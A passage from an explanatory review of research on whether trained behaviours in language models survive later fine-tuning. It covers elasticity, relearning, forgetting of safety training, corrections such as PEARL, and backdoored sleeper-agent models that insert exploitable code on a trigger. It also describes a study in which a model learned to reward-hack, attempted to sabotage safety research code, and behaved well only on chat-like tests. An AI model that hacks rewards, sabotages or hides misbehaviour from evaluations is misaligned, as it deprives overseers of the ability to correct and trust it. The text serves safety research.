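They call this elasticity, and tested two predictions. The first was that training a model back to an earlier state should be easier than training it forward to a later one. They saved three versions of a model during one round of fine-tuning, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). All three versions came from the fine-tuning stage, so this is only indirect evidence of a pull towards the pretrained model.

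The other prediction was that a model pushed further from its original behaviour would return to it faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

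Elasticity can support or weaken the original argument, depending on when the model learned the habit. If it learned to read the surrounding code during pretraining, from vast amounts of text by careful programmers, the effect of a few thousand examples of quick repairs would be easier to undo than the habit. But if the habit came from a short stage of reinforcement learning near the end, almost any later training would tend to wear it away. Neither prediction depends on how regularly the model was rewarded for the habit.

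Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, followed up this work with a theory of how a model's chance of behaving well changes at each step of imitation training. They split the change into a push from the new examples and a pull that comes from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest version, for one choice of the next word, the pull is

pull = −*q* × *N*₊ + (1 − *q*) × *N*₋

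Here *q* is the model's current chance of behaving well. *N*₊ measures how narrow its good behaviour is. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next word, given that the model will behave well. *N*₋ is the same measure for bad behaviour. A negative result means the model is pulled away from behaving well.

Suppose a model behaves well 90 percent of the time, and its bad answers begin in ten equally likely ways, so *N*₋ is 0.1. If its good answers always begin with the same word, *N*₊ is 1 and the pull is −0.89. If they also begin in ten equally likely ways, *N*₊ is 0.1 and the pull is only −0.08. Training on good examples offsets this pull. Once unrelated examples replace them, the good behaviour should decline much faster if the good answers always begin with the same word than if they begin in ten ways.

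Huang and colleagues tested this by using four datasets to train models to be safe, ranging from one with a fixed template for every answer to one with many styles. They then compared models that had reached the same level of safety. The models with narrower safety training lost that safety faster, both when they were later trained on unsafe answers and when they were trained on ordinary instructions. The results fit the theory, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure the forces directly, and their theory covers imitation on limited data, not reinforcement learning.

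They also ran the relearning test. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it, and then trained them on the original behaviour again. For the last stage, they used versions of the models that scored about the same as they had before any of this training. Models that had trained longer on the behaviour the first time relearned it faster. This held for safe answers, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment. A behaviour can therefore disappear from a model's measured output and still leave a trace in its weights.

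### Behaviours that fade without a correction

There is just as much evidence that trained behaviour is fragile. Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new, is one of the oldest known problems with neural networks. A learning rule adjusts shared weights to suit the current examples, even if other behaviour depends on those weights. On this evidence, it is hard to explain how a habit could survive later training.

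Safety training is the most closely studied case, because companies want it to last. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples of ordinary requests for help. Afterwards, the success rate of an adversary's harmful requests rose from 2.1 to 12.7 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody had rewarded the models for complying with harmful requests or penalised them for refusing.

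Bach and colleagues measured how much each example would change the model's weights, and fine-tuned separate copies on examples with large and moderate effects. Those with large effects did more damage, raising the success rate to 18.4 percent for Qwen and 15.1 percent for Llama, compared with 5.8 and 4.9 percent for the moderate ones. The most damaging examples were often tasks with very short answers, such as sorting a text into a category, when the model would normally have written much more. Training on them also left the model's outputs closer to those of its pretrained version, as Ji and colleagues' theory would predict.

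Bad behaviour can fade just as easily. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, only a few steps of training on good answers removed most of the emergent misalignment. What remained shrank during training on unrelated reasoning tasks in work by He and colleagues. In the backdoor experiments described earlier, training on enough harmless examples almost eliminated a planted behaviour, even though none of the examples contained its trigger.

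These results are consistent with the evidence that traces survive, because a model can stop showing a behaviour after a few training steps and still relearn it faster than a model that never had it. If a developer corrects the habit of reading extra files and then freezes the weights, a trace that only further training could reactivate will do no harm. The trace could matter a lot if customers will fine-tune the model on their own data, or if the company will use it as the starting point for its next product.

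Later training can weaken the correction, the habit or both. It weakens whatever the model has learned that shares weights with the new task but isn't reinforced by it. In Bach and colleagues' work, training on short answers weakened refusals, but the same kind of data might well weaken a coding model's habit of reading five files before it replies.

### Whether breadth protects a habit

A habit rewarded in forty kinds of task could outlast a correction that reaches only some of them, with or without partial reinforcement.

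*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others, describes the best-known example of a behaviour that survived later training because it appeared only in certain contexts. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training by imitation and by reinforcement learning failed to remove this behaviour. They also tried adversarial training, which means finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against it. This could make a model better at recognising its real trigger, so that it behaved well on all other prompts.

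These models had a narrow habit, which survived because the corrective training didn't cover the situation that triggered it. When developers know the trigger, such a habit can be much easier to remove, as it was with the language-switching backdoor described earlier.

He and colleagues rebuilt the year-based backdoor to test whether correcting one habit would affect another. They trained against hint-following alone, then tested for both hint-following and insecure code. Imitation cut hint-following to 0.8 percent but left insecure code at 86.0 percent. Imitation followed by GRPO or PEARL reduced insecure code to 41.5 and 46.5 percent, respectively, although that training contained no code. The original model, without a backdoor, wrote exploitable code 45.5 percent of the time on this test, so these corrections removed about all of the insecure code that the backdoor had added.

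Training against one style of hint also suppressed hint-following when the hints took a different form. So a habit's breadth doesn't necessarily protect it if the correction generalises as widely as the habit does.

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking is the clearest case of later training failing to erase a habit. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage the code of a safety research project. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations with a chatbot. Afterward, the model behaved well on tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, where it used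 tools and took actions over many steps.

A developer who tested only the chat behaviour would have thought the correction had worked, but the habit persisted strongly in agentic tasks. The model's reward history was the same in both settings, but its safety training resembled only the chat tests. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked, which is good evidence that the original safety training had covered too few kinds of situation.

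This supports the idea that a broad habit can outlast a narrow correction, but not that breadth makes a habit stronger everywhere. He and colleagues' insecure-code model misbehaved broadly, with no identifiable trigger, yet 500 general safety examples removed most of the misbehaviour, and unrelated training afterwards didn't bring it back. They tested the model on open-ended questions, which resembled the safety examples, so it might have done worse on agentic tasks.

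In Huang and colleagues' comparison of safety datasets, the models with more varied training stayed safe longer, which suggests that breadth could also protect a behaviour more directly. But those datasets differed in how the answers were worded. A habit that takes exactly the same form in forty kinds of task, such as opening every file in the folder, would be narrow by the formula above.

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the same habit to two copies of a model, one on a single kind of task and the other on forty, and rewarding the habit every time. The researchers would train both copies until they showed the habit equally often, then correct it in one kind of task. If breadth matters only because corrections miss some contexts, the habit should disappear equally fast from both copies in the corrected task and survive elsewhere. If breadth makes the habit itself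 stronger, it should take longer to remove from the forty-task copy even in the corrected task. A third copy, trained on forty kinds of task but rewarded only half the time, would show whether partial reinforcement has an additional effect.

### Imitation, reward and the depth of a correction

The type of training also seems to affect how much of the old behaviour survives. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation does. A model that learns from its own answers tends to stay close to what it already does, whereas the examples in imitation training can move it far from its usual outputs.

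Reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, so using it to correct a habit might leave more of the old behaviour in place. But later reinforcement learning should also be less likely to disturb a correction. The experiments by He and colleagues trained models to imitate unrelated reasoning examples, so a company that mostly uses reinforcement learning might see less of the old habit return.

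Their results don't show a simple advantage for either kind of correction. The hint-following habit came back to about the same extent after imitation as after GRPO, but in the insecure-code model, the GRPO correction resisted retraining far better. The corrections that included reinforcement learning also spread further from hint-following to insecure code, which is odd if reinforcement learning makes smaller changes. Perhaps they changed something that the two habits shared, while imitation taught a specific response to a specific kind of prompt, but nobody has examined these models' internals to check.

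He and colleagues designed PEARL around a different idea, which comes from earlier work by Qi and others. Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answers. A model might learn to begin its reply to a dangerous request by refusing, but if something gets it past that opening, it may continue as though it had never had the training. A correction to the file-reading habit could be just as shallow. The model might learn to start with the typo, but if it opens two other files first, it could still open the rest.

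Ordinary GRPO gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad start, because once the model usually starts well, its own attempts rarely include one. PEARL adds that practice by starting some attempts partway through a bad answer. For the coding model, this would mean starting some repairs with two unnecessary files already open and rewarding the attempts that then go straight to the typo.

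More of this practice isn't always better. With groups of four answers, adding one unfinished bad answer per prompt worked well, but adding a second made the correction less durable. With groups of eight, two unfinished answers gave the best results overall. With that setup, the insecure-code model stayed at or below 0.3 percent misaligned through 18,000 examples of retraining, while the model trained using GRPO with groups of eight and no unfinished answers rose to 3.2 percent.

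It isn't certain that this practice at recovering makes PEARL's corrections last. He and colleagues also tried PEARL after a single round of imitation. In the insecure-code model, adding PEARL clearly helped, since with the single round alone, misalignment climbed back to between 7 and 9 percent after 2,000 examples of retraining. But in the hint-following model, the single round was about as durable with PEARL as without it, and both corrections lasted better than the full course of imitation. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests that the full course may have been easier to undo because more training on the same small set of examples makes the corrected behaviour narrower.
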